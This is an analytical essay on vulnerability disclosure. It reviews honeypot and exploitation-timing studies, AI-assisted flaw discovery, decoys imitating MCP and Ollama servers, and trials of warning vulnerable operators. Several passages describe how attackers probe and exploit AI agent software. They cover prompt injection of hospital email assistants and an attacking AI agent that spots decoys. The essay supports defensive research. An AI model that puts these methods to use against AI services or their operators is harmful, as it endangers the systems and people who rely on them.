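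The age of the flaws explains part of this. The patched flaws that nobody attacked had been public for almost three years on average, and attackers may have lost interest in them long before. Suppose attackers make one attempt a day on every flaw less than a year old and ignore the rest. If half of the unpatched flaws but only a tenth of the patched ones are that new, unpatched flaws average 0.5 attempts a day and patched ones average 0.1. Patching then seems to prevent 80 percent of attacks, even though it has no effect in this example.

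The sample is also biased because the flaws came from a public database, so it includes only secret flaws that later became known. Some of these may have come to light because attackers were using them. We can therefore infer little about a typical undiscovered flaw from the average for secret flaws. The data do suggest that attackers sometimes know of a flaw long before it is published, since publication was still 253 days away on average when the honeypots recorded attacks on a secret flaw.

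To deal with these problems, the economists compared the same flaws over time and then adjusted for how long each flaw and its patch had been public, but their results varied with the method.

| Method | Effect of publishing a flaw without a patch (attacks per host per day) | Effect of patching a flaw that is already public (attacks per host per day) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple averages | 0.10 fewer | 0.38 fewer |
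| Changes between periods, as printed | 0.74 more | 0.48 fewer |
| Changes between periods, with a sign corrected | 0.25 more | Almost none |
| Regression that compares each flaw with itself | 0.11 more | 0.17 more |
| Regression that also allows for age | A jump, then a decline | About 31 fewer, then a gradual rise |

The third row corrects a sign error in the paper. Average attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 to 0.28 a day between two periods in January 2003, but the paper records this as a rise of 1.96 and uses that figure in its averages. Correcting the sign shrinks the estimated effect of publication by two thirds and eliminates the estimated benefit of a patch.

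The economists relied mostly on the regression that allows for age. In it, attacks rise when someone publishes a flaw and then decline, and a patch for a public flaw reduces them sharply. When the patch itself reveals a secret flaw, attacks jump and then fall. These directions are plausible, but the estimated sizes are not, because a patch cannot prevent 31 attacks a day on a typical published flaw if the honeypots recorded only 0.45. In the paper's description of a typical flaw, publication raises attacks only from about 5 a day to 5.2.

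Honeypots recorded the first attack an average of 40 days after publication when there was no patch, and 16 days after when a patch came out at the same time. This is consistent with attackers learning from patches, but vendors may also have had patches ready for the flaws that attackers found most attractive. Honeypots record only attempted attacks, so they cannot show how many real operators had already installed the patch, and they miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation.

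### Earlier attacks, but no more of them

In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) studied real companies instead of decoys. They analysed 2.4 billion alerts from 960 firms' intrusion detection systems, which watch networks for signs of attack. The alerts date from 2006 and 2007, according to a summary by Siddharth Bhattacharya. Mitra and Ransbotham matched the alerts to a national vulnerability database and compared flaws that finders published immediately with flaws that finders first reported privately.

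Attacks on the immediately published flaws spread faster and reached more of the firms. A firm that had not yet been attacked was also more likely to suffer its first attack on any given day. The total number of attacks was about the same under both kinds of disclosure, because attacks on immediately published flaws both started and ended sooner. An earlier version of the work, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, found a slightly lower volume under immediate disclosure.

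Ransbotham and Mitra explained the early end of attacks in a post for the LSE Business Review. Attackers abandon a flaw when attacks on it stop working, so an early end suggests that operators had protected themselves sooner. Ransbotham and Mitra therefore declined to conclude that private reporting is better.

The same number of attacks can do more damage if they come earlier, because fewer systems are protected then. The alerts do not show which attempts succeeded. Part of the apparent acceleration may also be earlier detection, because the systems that raise the alerts recognise many attacks by known patterns, and someone who has the details of a flaw can write the pattern sooner.

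Full disclosure had a larger effect when people reported many flaws at once. Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that attackers may prefer these busy periods because security staff have to divide their attention. If so, the same publication does more harm in a busy month, and nearly all months of 2026 so far have been busy.

### How long attackers take now

The honeypot study's 40 and 16 days are early measurements of time to exploitation, the time between a vulnerability's publication and the first confirmed attack that uses it. Security companies now report such figures regularly. The most detailed recent count is *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) by VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities and keeps a list of those that attackers are known to have used. It added 495 vulnerabilities to the list in the first half of 2026. The median time from publication to the first evidence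 of an attack was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025.

The median covers only these 495 flaws, some of them many years old. It excludes flaws with no known exploitation, which are the great majority. The number of flaws added to the list equalled 1.4 percent of the number newly published in the same six months. Published flaws in general have no median time to exploitation, because attackers never use most of them.

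The full counts give a better idea of what changed.

| First evidence of an attack | Flaws added in 2025 | Flaws added in the first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days after | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days after | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| 1 to 2 years after | 92 (10%) | 56 (11%) |
| 2 to 4 years after | 117 (13%) | 37 (7%) |
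| More than 4 years after | 111 (13%) | 55 (11%) |
| Total | 884 | 495 |

The share with evidence of an attack within a month of publication was 38 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in 2026. The median fell mainly because attacks one month to one year after publication became more common and attacks on flaws older than two years became rarer.

The age of the flaws matters here as it did in 2006. Finders published 45 percent more flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the six months before, so a larger share of the flaws attackers can choose from is new. That alone would lower the median, even if attackers took as long as before to exploit each flaw. The share exploited by the day of publication has no clear trend either. It was 23.6 percent in 2024 and about 29 percent in 2025, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026), and then fell to 23.4 percent.

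Other published figures differ from the 80 days because they measure different things. Rapid7 reports a median of 5.0 days, down from 8.5, between a flaw's publication and its entry in the catalogue of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. That catalogue is much more selective. VulnCheck saw attacks on 61 of its 495 flaws on its own decoy machines, and only 12 of those 61 were in CISA's catalogue. A Google report gives a mean of minus seven days, meaning the average attack came a week before the patch. Each figure is correct for its own population, but an operator can't use any of them to predict how long a newly published flaw will go unattacked.

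Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* reports that operators' median time to patch grew by 11 days in a year, and that attackers got in through a vulnerability in 31 percent of breaches. The combination of more published flaws and slower patching resembles the conditions in which Mitra and Ransbotham found full disclosure most harmful.

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found little sign that AI had made flaws more dangerous by mid-2026. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws found with AI's help, or 1.3 percent, about the same as the rate for all flaws. The report concluded that AI's effect had been "real but modest". But its figures end in June, before several of the events that have most worried software maintainers.

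More exploit code also exists than before, though much of it is poor. In a separate count, VulnCheck found more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 flaws published in 2025. The number of flaws with an exploit in the same year rose by 16.5 percent, but AI produced much of the new code, and some of it did not work. A count of public exploits therefore overstates what attackers can do, and defenders lose time working out which exploits work.

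### From months to minutes

React2Shell, a flaw in widely used software for building websites, let strangers run code on a server. It became public on 3 December 2025, along with its patch. Within hours, Amazon's security researchers saw groups linked to China trying to exploit it, in some cases with public exploit code that did not work. In the honeypot study, attackers took an average of 16 days to try to exploit a flaw published with a patch.

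Attackers have also been quick to target software for building AI agents. In 2026, they exploited a flaw in Langflow, a program for assembling agents from ready-made parts, 20 hours after it was published. The first attempt to exploit a flaw in marimo, a programming notebook, came nine hours after the warning, although nobody had published an exploit. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) reports both times, which come from the security company Sysdig.

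VulnCheck counted 28 exploited flaws in AI products in the first half of 2026, including flaws in Langflow and in Flowise, another program for building agents. On VulnCheck's decoy machines, attackers who got in through two other Langflow flaws stole credentials, installed cryptocurrency miners and tried to reach neighbouring systems. CISA's catalogue contained neither flaw, so an operator who patched only what CISA lists would have left both open.

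These exploitation times, measured in hours, come from cases that someone found worth reporting, and flaws that attackers ignore for a year don't get that kind of coverage. The cases show how quickly attackers can exploit flaws in agent software, but not how quickly they usually do.

Attackers sometimes do not need a published flaw. In January 2026, Fogel and Cohen set up a decoy of the gateway through which users reach Clawdbot, a newly popular AI agent that thousands of people had installed on their own machines. The real gateway required no password by default until late that month. *Caught in the Wild* (2026) reports that the first probes reached the decoy within minutes, and that within hours attackers were sending requests written specifically for Clawdbot.

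The fastest response to a public fix involves cohttp, a library for handling web traffic in the programming language OCaml. In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, who maintains cohttp, received a private report from someone who had used an AI model to find a flaw that let outsiders request files they should not see. Before studying the report closely, Madhavapeddy asked his own AI agent to look for problems in the same general area of the code. One model refused, but another found several related flaws, and his agent produced a working exploit for a local server in under a minute.

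He then posted the fix publicly so that other developers could check it, but did not announce its importance. About ten minutes later, his own website began receiving requests of the kind the fix was meant to stop. He concluded that automated programs were watching public code for security fixes.

The ten minutes are weaker evidence than they appear. Automated scanners have tried this kind of request on websites for many years, and Madhavapeddy did not report how often his site received such requests before the fix, so some of the probes could be a coincidence. The experiment with his own agent is more convincing because it did not depend on what strangers were doing. It shows that a vague description of where to look was enough for the agent to find and exploit a flaw.

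The fix was also public for some time before ordinary users could install it. *Zehn Minuten vom Patch zum Angriff* (Cornelißen, 2026) dates the fix to 14 August and the release of the corrected version to 28 August, two weeks later. Madhavapeddy, who released that version, gives the date as 22 August, which makes the gap eight days. During the gap, anyone who read the fix could attack users who had no corrected release to install.

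### Whether secrecy still buys time

Madhavapeddy thinks that embargoes no longer protect the users of open-source software. A question on a mailing list or an odd change in the code can be enough to set someone else's agent searching for the flaw. He cites a 2024 experiment in which an agent built on GPT-4 exploited 87 percent of 15 known flaws when it was given their published descriptions, but 7 percent without them. Models are now far stronger, so the 7 percent figure is out of date, but the gap still illustrates his point that a description saves the attacker most of the search.

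A Linux embargo failed in a similar way after a flaw called Copy Fail was discovered. Hyunwoo Kim noticed that the first fixes were insufficient and posted a better one openly, but told only a closed list of engineers why it mattered. An outsider read the change, understood its purpose and made that public. Developers had long relied on such fixes going unnoticed among thousands of ordinary changes. This worked because the changes were tedious for people to read, but that tedium is no obstacle to reading them with AI models.

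In April 2026, Jeremy Stanley, an open-source maintainer, asked colleagues on a security mailing list whether embargoes still made sense for flaws that people find with language models, since he was tempted to assume that anyone else could find them just as easily. Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that it depends on how much the search cost. Anyone can find a flaw that a small model finds on a home computer, but not everyone can spend the tens of thousands of dollars on computing that some flaws take to find. Dahlman added that dropping the embargo does not produce a fix sooner and may slow developers down, because it interrupts them when they already have too many reports.

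AI has therefore not made all secrecy pointless. The probability *q* from the earlier example, that attackers find a weakness themselves, is high for weaknesses that are cheap to find and lower for expensive ones. It also rises as models improve and computing gets cheaper, which favours short embargoes over none.

On 26 October 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, began to handle reports of low and medium severity in public, while keeping serious ones private. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* gave the workload as the reason. About ten new reports were arriving each day, and 13 confirmed flaws were waiting. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, on daniel.haxx.se, explains that fixes had already been visible in the project's public code for perhaps several weeks before the formal announcement. The embargo on minor flaws therefore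 took effort to maintain and hid less than it seemed to.

PHP2Shell tested the other case, a severe flaw that took experts and several AI models to find. PHP is a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. A team at the security company Wiz discovered the first flaw on 19 August 2026 and reported to PHP's security team on 24 August, according to Wiz's timeline (reproduced in Willison, 2026). The PHP team acknowledged the report four weeks later, on 21 September, and released patches on 21 October.

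Word of the vulnerability leaked shortly before the patches came out on 21 October. A video helped people write exploits, which circulated more widely that day. By 26 October, nobody had reported mass exploitation.

The outcome does not fit the view that attackers already know every flaw AI can find. If many of them had known this one during the 58 days between the report and the patch, someone would probably have noticed attacks on such common software. However, five days is a short time, and quiet break-ins may come to light months later. The publicity may also have helped, since operators who hear about a flaw on the news are more likely to install the patch. Schneier expected publication to have this benefit, though in this case it came with a patch.

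*Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) lists seven other security problems from about the same time as PHP2Shell, including flaws in the code-hosting software GitLab and in LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to AI models. Operators had to choose which to deal with first, and they were more likely to start with PHP2Shell because it was famous, though its fame had little to do with how much danger it posed to any particular operator.

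### From details of flaws to vulnerability rates

None of these studies tested the effect of publishing how common a vulnerability is. The economists compared flaws whose details were public with those whose details were secret, and the incidents of 2025 and 2026 began with a patch, a warning or a particular weakness. These findings apply to prevalence data only where publishing a rate would change vendors' or attackers' behaviour for the same reasons.

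Vendors have partly different reasons to respond to a published vulnerability rate than to a published vulnerability. A rate that names their product puts pressure on them mainly because buyers compare products, rather than because customers face extra attacks. The 35 days in the 2010 estimate therefore cannot be used to predict how fast a vendor would respond to a poor score.

The cohttp experiment suggests that a published rate can give attackers a hint if it names the product, a risk that older evidence would not have shown. For example, a researcher might report that 60 percent of installations of one product let strangers read private files through an unpatched flaw. This identifies only the product and the type of flaw, but an AI agent may be able to work out how to exploit it. Researchers can reduce the risk by waiting for the patch before they publish the rate, or by reporting a broader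 category of weakness. Waiting helps much less with prompt injection, which has no complete patch.

Data on how common a flaw is can also stay useful for a long time. Of the 495 flaws in VulnCheck's count, 148 had been public for more than a year before the first evidence of an attack. Operators often treat an old flaw that nobody has exploited as harmless, and a survey showing that many systems still have it could change their minds. The same survey could just as easily convince attackers that the flaw is worth exploiting. Operators have the better chance of using the information if a patch has long been available and they only need to install it.

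Researchers with survey data also have more choice about when to publish than someone who has just found a dangerous flaw. If they have spent months measuring a rate, they can usually wait another two weeks to publish it. If attackers do favour busy periods, a researcher with a survey of weak AI agents ready in the week of PHP2Shell could have held it until operators had time to read it.

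## Whether attackers use public lists of exposed systems

Publishing a list of exposed systems helps attackers only if they would use it and could not easily make their own. An experiment with decoys and a study of hacked websites both found that attackers look up their targets. More recent decoys, which imitate AI services, have also recorded attackers compiling their own lists.

### Decoys that search engines could see

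Censys and Shodan are search engines that continually scan the internet for connected machines and let users look up which addresses respond and what software runs there. They are much like the Netcraft database that Farmer wanted off the public internet in 1996. Someone who searches for a product with a known flaw gets something close to an instance list, although an entry does not mean that the machine is vulnerable.

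Izhikevich, Tran and colleagues (2023) tested whether attackers do this in *Cloud Watching* by putting 33 decoys on Stanford University's network. The decoys imitated websites and two kinds of remote login, SSH and the older, unencrypted Telnet. The researchers hid eight decoys from both search engines, at addresses that had hosted nothing for at least four years. Another 18 were at addresses unused for just as long, but the researchers let one search engine see one service on each. The remaining seven were also hidden during the experiment, but at addresses where the search engines had previously listed a web page.

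Most of the study used decoys at five cloud providers in 23 countries. Cloud companies reuse addresses, so a decoy there can attract attackers looking for a previous tenant, whereas the researchers knew the history of Stanford's addresses. The Stanford results probably carry over to the cloud, because about 89 percent of the addresses that contacted the cloud decoys also contacted decoys on university networks.

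The table shows attacks per hour on each group as a multiple of the rate on the hidden decoys. An attack here means an attempt to log in, bypass a login or change something on the machine.

| Service | Censys lists it now | Shodan lists it now | The address was listed in the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | 4.0 | 5.8 | 7.3 |
| SSH | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Telnet | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

Every group received more attacks than the hidden decoys. Traffic to the listed services also came in short bursts, as one would expect if attackers visited after finding an entry. Attackers tried about three times as many different SSH passwords on the listed services as on the hidden ones. Scanners from three networks probed the web decoys but skipped every one that Censys listed, apparently using Censys to decide which systems to avoid.

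A list should matter less to attackers who try every address anyway, and the cloud data partly support this. Of the addresses that attacked Telnet decoys in the cloud, 94 percent also contacted a large block of unused addresses, so they were probably not choosing targets carefully. Listing made the least difference for Telnet. It made more difference for SSH, where the share was only 7.5 percent. Websites don't fit the pattern, since listing had its largest effect there even though the share was 84 percent.

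The exact multiples are uncertain because each figure for a currently listed service comes from only three addresses. The same study found that identical decoys in one place can receive very different traffic. One of four decoys in Singapore drew visits from about a thousand times as many addresses in a single Mexican network as the others did. The researchers discuss only the statistically significant increases, which include one from each row (7.3 for websites, 2.8 for SSH and 1.6 for Telnet).

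Another problem with the 7.3 figure is that the previously listed addresses had been scanning the whole internet for research for at least two years, so attackers could have noticed them in their own logs without using a search engine. If the old listing was the cause, taking down a list does not undo its effect, and the next user of an address may be attacked too.

The experiment also compares listed machines with machines hidden from both search engines, but most servers in a survey of AI agents would already be visible to both. So publishing a researcher's list would presumably have a smaller effect than these multiples, though the experiment did not measure how much smaller.

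### Searches that led to break-ins

Real break-ins provide a check on the results from decoys. Moore and Clayton (2011), in *The Impact of Public Information on Phishing Attack and Defense*, studied websites that criminals had hacked to host phishing pages, which imitate a bank or shop to collect passwords. According to *Evil Searching*, a 2009 Light Blue Touchpaper blog post about the first version of the work, some operators had left their visitor statistics open to anyone, including the search terms that had brought people to the site. On 204 hacked machines, somebody had arrived by searching for software with a known flaw, for an existing phishing page or for a tool that an earlier intruder had left behind.

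Moore and Clayton concluded that such searches triggered at least 18 percent of the break-ins. The true share may be higher, because the statistics did not record searches that attackers ran with an automated tool. The timing makes coincidence unlikely. The researchers had daily records for 25 cases in which intruders broke into a site a second time. The search came on the day of the second break-in in 20 cases, earlier in four and later in one.

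Intruders returned to 19 percent of all phishing sites within six months, but to nearly half of those where the researchers had found such searches. Searching probably does not explain the whole difference. Outdated software turns up in searches and is also easy to break into by other means, and an operator who leaves visitor statistics public may be careless in other ways.

PhishTank, a public blacklist, had a different effect. It publishes the addresses of phishing pages, so any criminal can use it to find sites that somebody has already broken into. Yet in the 2009 paper intruders returned to the blacklisted sites no more often than to sites known only within closed groups, and in the 2011 version they returned less often. The 2011 version also reports a lower overall rate of return, 17 percent within a year, even though it counts returns over twice as long a period as the 2009 paper.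 The two versions must therefore differ in their samples or definitions, which may partly explain the apparent improvement for blacklisted sites.

The post's explanation is that blacklisting got sites repaired, which outweighed the help it gave to criminals. A search engine for software versions doesn't alert the owners of weak sites, so its results stay useful to later attackers. A blacklist entry reaches people who want the phishing page removed, such as the bank it imitates and the company that hosts it. Browsers can also block a blacklisted page, which makes the site less useful to later phishers. Opening the blacklist to the public did no measurable harm, which is more striking because the closed groups were also trying to remove phishing pages.

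A public list of open MCP servers would probably be more like the search engine than PhishTank. A bank harmed by a phishing page can pay someone to have it removed, but an open MCP server mainly endangers its own operator, who may never see the list. The entry also stays accurate until that operator acts. A blacklist of servers that attackers have already taken over would be closer to PhishTank, because hosting companies would have a reason to act on it.

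### Decoys that imitate AI services

In late 2025, GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, set up three kinds of decoy MCP server. One was open, one required a key, and one imitated a developer's machine that had leaked its key. Visitors found every decoy within days, but none tried an attack specific to MCP. mbgsec's *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (2025) pointed out that the project had not tested whether attackers reach servers through their public code on GitHub, which is a plausible route.

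In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (2026), Cohen and Fogel, who also ran the Clawdbot decoy, report 35,000 attack sessions on decoy AI services in December 2025 and January 2026. By late January, 60 percent of the traffic came from visitors looking for MCP servers. OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform* summarises a later experiment by unnamed researchers, who ran an open MCP decoy from May to July 2026. About 1,000 sources reached it, 596 of them used the protocol correctly, and 24 went on to run commands, read files or look for stored secrets. Calls to the decoy's tools rose from 39 in May to 877 by mid-July, but so few sources made them that one or two busy visitors could account for much of the rise.

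Some attackers wanted free use of a language model through these services. Cohen and Fogel traced one group to a business that resold access at 40 to 60 percent below the normal price. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes attackers who used a decoy as a backup for their own team of AI agents after their paid credit ran out. Another attacker ran an automated hacking agent through a decoy and directed it at a French online shop, whose records would presumably have pointed to the decoy's owner.

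Other attackers wanted passwords and keys. LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to AI models, may hold the keys for every model provider a company uses. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes intruders who knew LiteLLM well enough to look for its master key in the computer's memory, since the key was not stored in a file. Intruders also installed cryptocurrency miners, one in a folder named to look like part of the coding tool Claude Code.

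The largest academic study, *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), found mostly reconnaissance. It ran four decoys of Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machine, for 84 days from the end of June 2026 and recorded 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses. About 79 percent of the requests were only for the server's list of models or its software version. Many of the rest contained trivial tasks such as a multiplication, probably to check that a model was really answering. A minority were attempts to read private files, run a cryptocurrency miner or make the model use tools.

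Counts of sessions or requests are a poor measure of the number of attackers. One address sent up to 63,690 requests to a single Ollama decoy. Two addresses produced 80,469 of the 91,403 sessions that GreyNoise recorded on its own Ollama decoys between October 2025 and January 2026. One of the two is in the block of addresses that Cohen and Fogel attribute to the resale business, so their company and GreyNoise probably counted some of the same visitors.

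### Whether these attackers had used a list

Cohen and Fogel state that the attackers found their targets through the search engines Shodan and Censys. Their evidence is that attempts to test a decoy came on average two to eight hours after public scanning of it. As they acknowledge, this delay is equally consistent with attackers watching the search engines and with attackers running their own scanners.

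Elzer and colleagues found that only 1,072 of the 2,793 addresses that visited the server requested its front page, which a visitor new to the server might be expected to try first. The people using the other addresses may have learned of the server from an index such as Shodan. They may also have scanned it earlier from different addresses, or gone straight to the requests that interested them.

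A decoy's log records what a visitor sent, but not whether the visitor had read a public list beforehand. The Stanford experiment addressed this by hiding some decoys from the search engines and comparing their traffic with that of the visible ones. None of the reports on AI decoys describes such a comparison, so they show that attackers come and roughly how soon, but not whether a published list brings them.

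Like the honeypots in the 2006 study, these decoys miss targeted attacks and cannot show whether an attack would succeed against a real system. Skilled attackers may also recognise decoys and leave. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test in which an attacking AI agent identified publicly available decoy software in 97 percent of cases when its instructions included clues about what to look for, and in 19 percent without them. As such agents spread, the logs may increasingly record only careless attackers.

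### Repeating the scan

Attackers who cannot get a list of open MCP servers can make one by scanning the internet. IPv4, the older and still common internet address system, has about 4.3 billion addresses. A scanner that sends a million probes a second could try them all in about 72 minutes, though checking the machines that answer takes longer. SANS Internet Storm Center, which collects reports of attacks, has seen scanners send an opening message in MCP's format and wait for a correct reply. A server that replies without requiring a password will usually also list its tools.

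Zenity has direct evidence of an attacker searching the internet for AI gateways. The attacker was working with OpenAI's coding agent Codex and accidentally sent a session through one of Zenity's decoys. The session contained a program for finding LiteLLM servers, along with some of its results. GreyNoise likewise thinks the visitor behind the 80,469 sessions was compiling a list of targets.

Attackers often don't even need a scanner. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports that MCP servers are now easy to identify in Censys's data, so an index exists regardless of what researchers withhold. That index also makes rates for named products more revealing than they look. In the invented survey, suppose the researcher publishes only that 60 percent of servers running product A are open. An attacker who looks up product A in a search engine gets up to 400 addresses, up to 240 of them open,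 and can try connecting to each to find out which.

Withholding a list of exposed systems does little to stop attackers who can scan for the flaw themselves. In the economic model, if a scan costs $100, withholding the list only reduces the attacker's profit from $7,000 to $6,900. Withholding the list prevents the attack only when no scan can find the flaw and the flaw is too rare for random attempts to be profitable.

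A private list is therefore most useful when it contains information that a scan cannot easily find. IPv6, the newer address system, has far too many addresses to try one by one, so a server there can stay unnoticed until somebody publishes its address. Moving a server to an unusual port, the numbered channel on which it accepts connections, protects it much less, because some scanners look for services on ports where those services don't normally run. Izhikevich and colleagues found that at least 15 percent of the scanners that contacted two standard web ports were looking for something other than an ordinary website.

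Vulnerability to prompt injection is also harder to find by scanning than a missing password. Suppose researchers test the email assistants of 50 hospitals, with permission, and learn which ones obey instructions hidden in a message. To learn the same thing, an outsider would have to send test messages to each hospital and find a way to see what its assistant did, and staff might notice. Publishing the names of the vulnerable hospitals would save attackers that work and risk.

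Researchers can make a list more useful even when anyone could repeat the scan behind it. They may work out which company owns each server, confirm that a flaw is real and remove decoys. Attackers who do their own scans will run into some decoys and reveal their own methods and IP addresses to the decoys' operators. A checked list would help them avoid this, so researchers have a reason to keep it private even if Censys already shows every address on it.

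## Field experiments with private notices and public rankings

Researchers can keep a list of vulnerable systems private and still warn each operator about its own machines. Since 2014, several teams have tested such notices by scanning the internet for a flaw, warning a random selection of the affected operators, and scanning again. Fewer studies have tested publicity, and the closest are experiments that publicly ranked organisations by how much spam came from their networks.

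### The Heartbleed trial

Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL software that many websites use to encrypt their traffic, let strangers read parts of a server's memory. It became public, along with a patch, on 7 April 2014. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) tracked the repairs. All but five of the 100 most popular websites had patched within a day, but progress elsewhere stalled after about two weeks. On 24 April the researchers still found 588,686 vulnerable machines.

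The researchers excluded devices that operators probably could not patch yet, which were more than half of the total, and machines belonging to two organisations that did not manage them directly. They looked up each network's address for abuse reports for the remaining 150,000 or so devices, then split the 4,648 contacts randomly in half. They emailed each contact a list of its vulnerable machines, on 28 April for one half and on 7 May for the other, which served as the control group until then.

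After eight days, 39.5 percent of the notified contacts had begun to patch, compared with 26.8 percent of those not yet notified. After the second group was also emailed, both groups reached about 57 percent.

A contact had "begun to patch" if at least one machine on its list was fixed, so a network with 500 vulnerable machines counted as soon as it repaired one. The share of machines repaired was probably much smaller than 39.5 percent. Between full scans on 24 April and 1 May, only 0.36 percent of the vulnerable machines that the team could compare became safe. That figure understates the effect of the notices, because it includes devices nobody could patch and leaves out servers that changed their security certificates.

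Notices to 258 of the 2,308 contacts in the first half could not be delivered, and 59 contacts sent replies written by a person. Of those who never replied, 59 percent had still patched something within three weeks. All 17 operators who answered a survey had already known about Heartbleed and had started to deal with it. They usually said that they did not control the remaining machines or that their own scans had missed them. For these operators at least, the useful part of the notice was the list of machines, which a published rate would not have given them.

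### Counting the extra repairs

Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues (2016), in *Hey, You Have a Problem*, ran a larger trial on websites. They found 43,865 sites with known flaws in WordPress, a program for building websites. Updates that fixed the flaws were already available. They divided the sites into five equal groups and sent warnings for all but one. Each of the other four groups was assigned a different channel: standard addresses such as the webmaster's, the address in the domain register, the hosting company, or emergency response teams that might pass the warning on.

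About a month later, 25.8 percent of the notified sites were safe, compared with 23.3 percent of the control group, a gain of only 2.5 percentage points. The researchers describe this as an 11.2 percent relative increase in repairs, though their printed counts give 10.8 percent.

The four notified groups contained 35,092 sites. At the control group's rate, 8,172 of them would have become safe anyway, mostly through routine updates. The actual number was 9,055, so the campaign produced about 883 extra repairs, or one for every 40 sites it tried to warn. The other 26,037 were still vulnerable. The true effect may be slightly larger, because some owners had sites in both the notified and control groups, and at least one administrator who heard about a single site repaired several.

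The same trial included 925 popular sites with flaws that their owners had probably never heard of. Of the notified sites, 12.6 percent became safe, compared with 2.2 percent of the control group. Although the relative gain was about 480 percent, far larger than the earlier 11 percent, the absolute gain was only about 10 points, and 647 of the 740 notified sites stayed vulnerable. Nine of the 93 repairs happened because an outside supplier fixed a script that all nine sites used. By chance, none of these sites was in the control group, so the result slightly overstates the effect of the notices. These repairs also show that one report can achieve much more when it reaches a supplier.

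In most cases where a flaw went unfixed, nobody had read the detailed report about it. Recipients opened only 2,064 of 35,832 such reports, or 5.8 percent, and about 40 percent of those who opened one then fixed the problem.

### Where the messages went

*Didn't You Hear Me?* (Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2018) describes the same team's 2017 trial on 24,536 websites. Some had WordPress flaws, and others had accidentally published the complete history of their code, which can contain passwords. Notices raised the repair rate from 13.0 to 24.1 percent for the exposed code, but only from 14.2 to 16.5 percent for WordPress.

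The researchers emailed one group messages with an image that loaded from their server, so they could detect when someone opened a message. Some mail programs do not load images, so the counts of opened emails below are minimums.

| Stage | Sites with exposed code | Sites with WordPress flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Sites in the group | 1,548 | 2,370 |
| Somebody opened the email | 490 | 642 |
| Somebody then viewed the detailed report | 129 | 96 |
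| The site was then repaired | 96 | 32 |

Spam filters probably stopped many of the messages. Recipients whose mail Google handled opened about 10 percent of them, while recipients with other providers opened 37 to 45 percent. In the first round, 85 percent of emails to addresses reserved for security reports bounced.

Three quarters of those who viewed a report on exposed code acted on it, but only a third of those who viewed one on WordPress flaws did. Filters do not explain this difference, though. Stock and his co-authors suggest that people who use code repositories tend to have technical skills, while a WordPress site that still lacks an old update may have no active maintainer. Among WordPress owners who had read the report, those who repaired their sites had last changed the content an average of 60 days earlier, compared with 115 days for the rest. When the team wrote again to 360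 owners who had read the report without acting, 15 replied, and six of them saw no need for a repair.

The researchers also tried letters, telephone calls and social media, and found none clearly better than email. But they used these channels only to reach owners who had already ignored the emails, so the comparison favored email.

### What makes operators act

In early 2016, a team that included Frank Li, who had also worked on the Heartbleed trial, compared three problems: industrial control systems that anyone could reach over the internet, firewalls that left machines open over IPv6, and servers that attackers used to amplify floods of traffic against others.

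Detailed emails sent directly to network operators worked best. For the industrial systems, the share of contacts that had fixed something after two weeks was three times as high as in the control group. For the firewalls, it was 2.4 times as high, but this is weaker evidence because the team had no unnotified group for that problem and used the operators' earlier behaviour as the comparison. No more than 18 percent of contacts in any group had acted, and fewer than 60 percent of those that acted fixed every machine.

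Sending the warnings through intermediaries worked less well. The researchers asked US-CERT, the American emergency response team, to distribute some of them to other countries' teams, and the result was indistinguishable from sending no warnings. One national team reported that it had received none. A second round of emails a month later made no difference, whereas Stock's team saw more repairs of exposed code after its first reminder and none after its second.

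The notices had no measurable effect on the amplifying servers. Their operators had received warnings before, and attackers were already misusing the machines. An operator also has less reason to hurry when the traffic mostly hurts others, which is the problem Schneier saw in vendors.

Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, tested notices whose recipients could lose money by ignoring them. They found 4,754 German websites that used Google Analytics without shortening visitors' IP addresses, which a German court had ruled unlawful. They varied the medium (letter or email), the sender (a private citizen, computer scientists or legal scholars) and what the message mentioned (privacy, the law, or the law and possible fines).

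By the end, 56.6 percent of notified owners had fixed the problem, compared with 9.2 percent of the control group. Among notified owners, the rate ranged from 33.9 percent for emails from computer scientists about privacy to 76.3 percent for letters from legal scholars. Before any reminders, 50 percent of owners whose notices mentioned fines had fixed the problem, compared with 30 percent of those whose notices mentioned only privacy. The rate was 44 percent for letters and 34 percent for emails. Seven months later, only 3.5 percent of the sites that had complied were in breach again.

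In the vendor model, a credible fine raises the share of the loss that the recipient bears. But several other conditions were also unusually favorable. The fix was a simple change to one setting and carried no risk of breaking the site. An operator who has to rebuild an agent's permissions faces a much harder job. German law also requires most websites to publish contact details, and the researchers collected the addresses by hand, so only 3.5 percent of the emails and 5.8 percent of the letters were returned as undeliverable.

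*Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) studied an internet provider that cut some customers with vulnerable devices off from most of the internet until they dealt with the problem. Of these customers, 87 percent fixed it, even though they could release themselves from quarantine. Among customers who received only an email, 76 percent did. More than half of the customers who received no notice also appeared to fix the problem, largely because vulnerable devices came and went by themselves, so the 76 percent figure alone would greatly overstate the email's effect.

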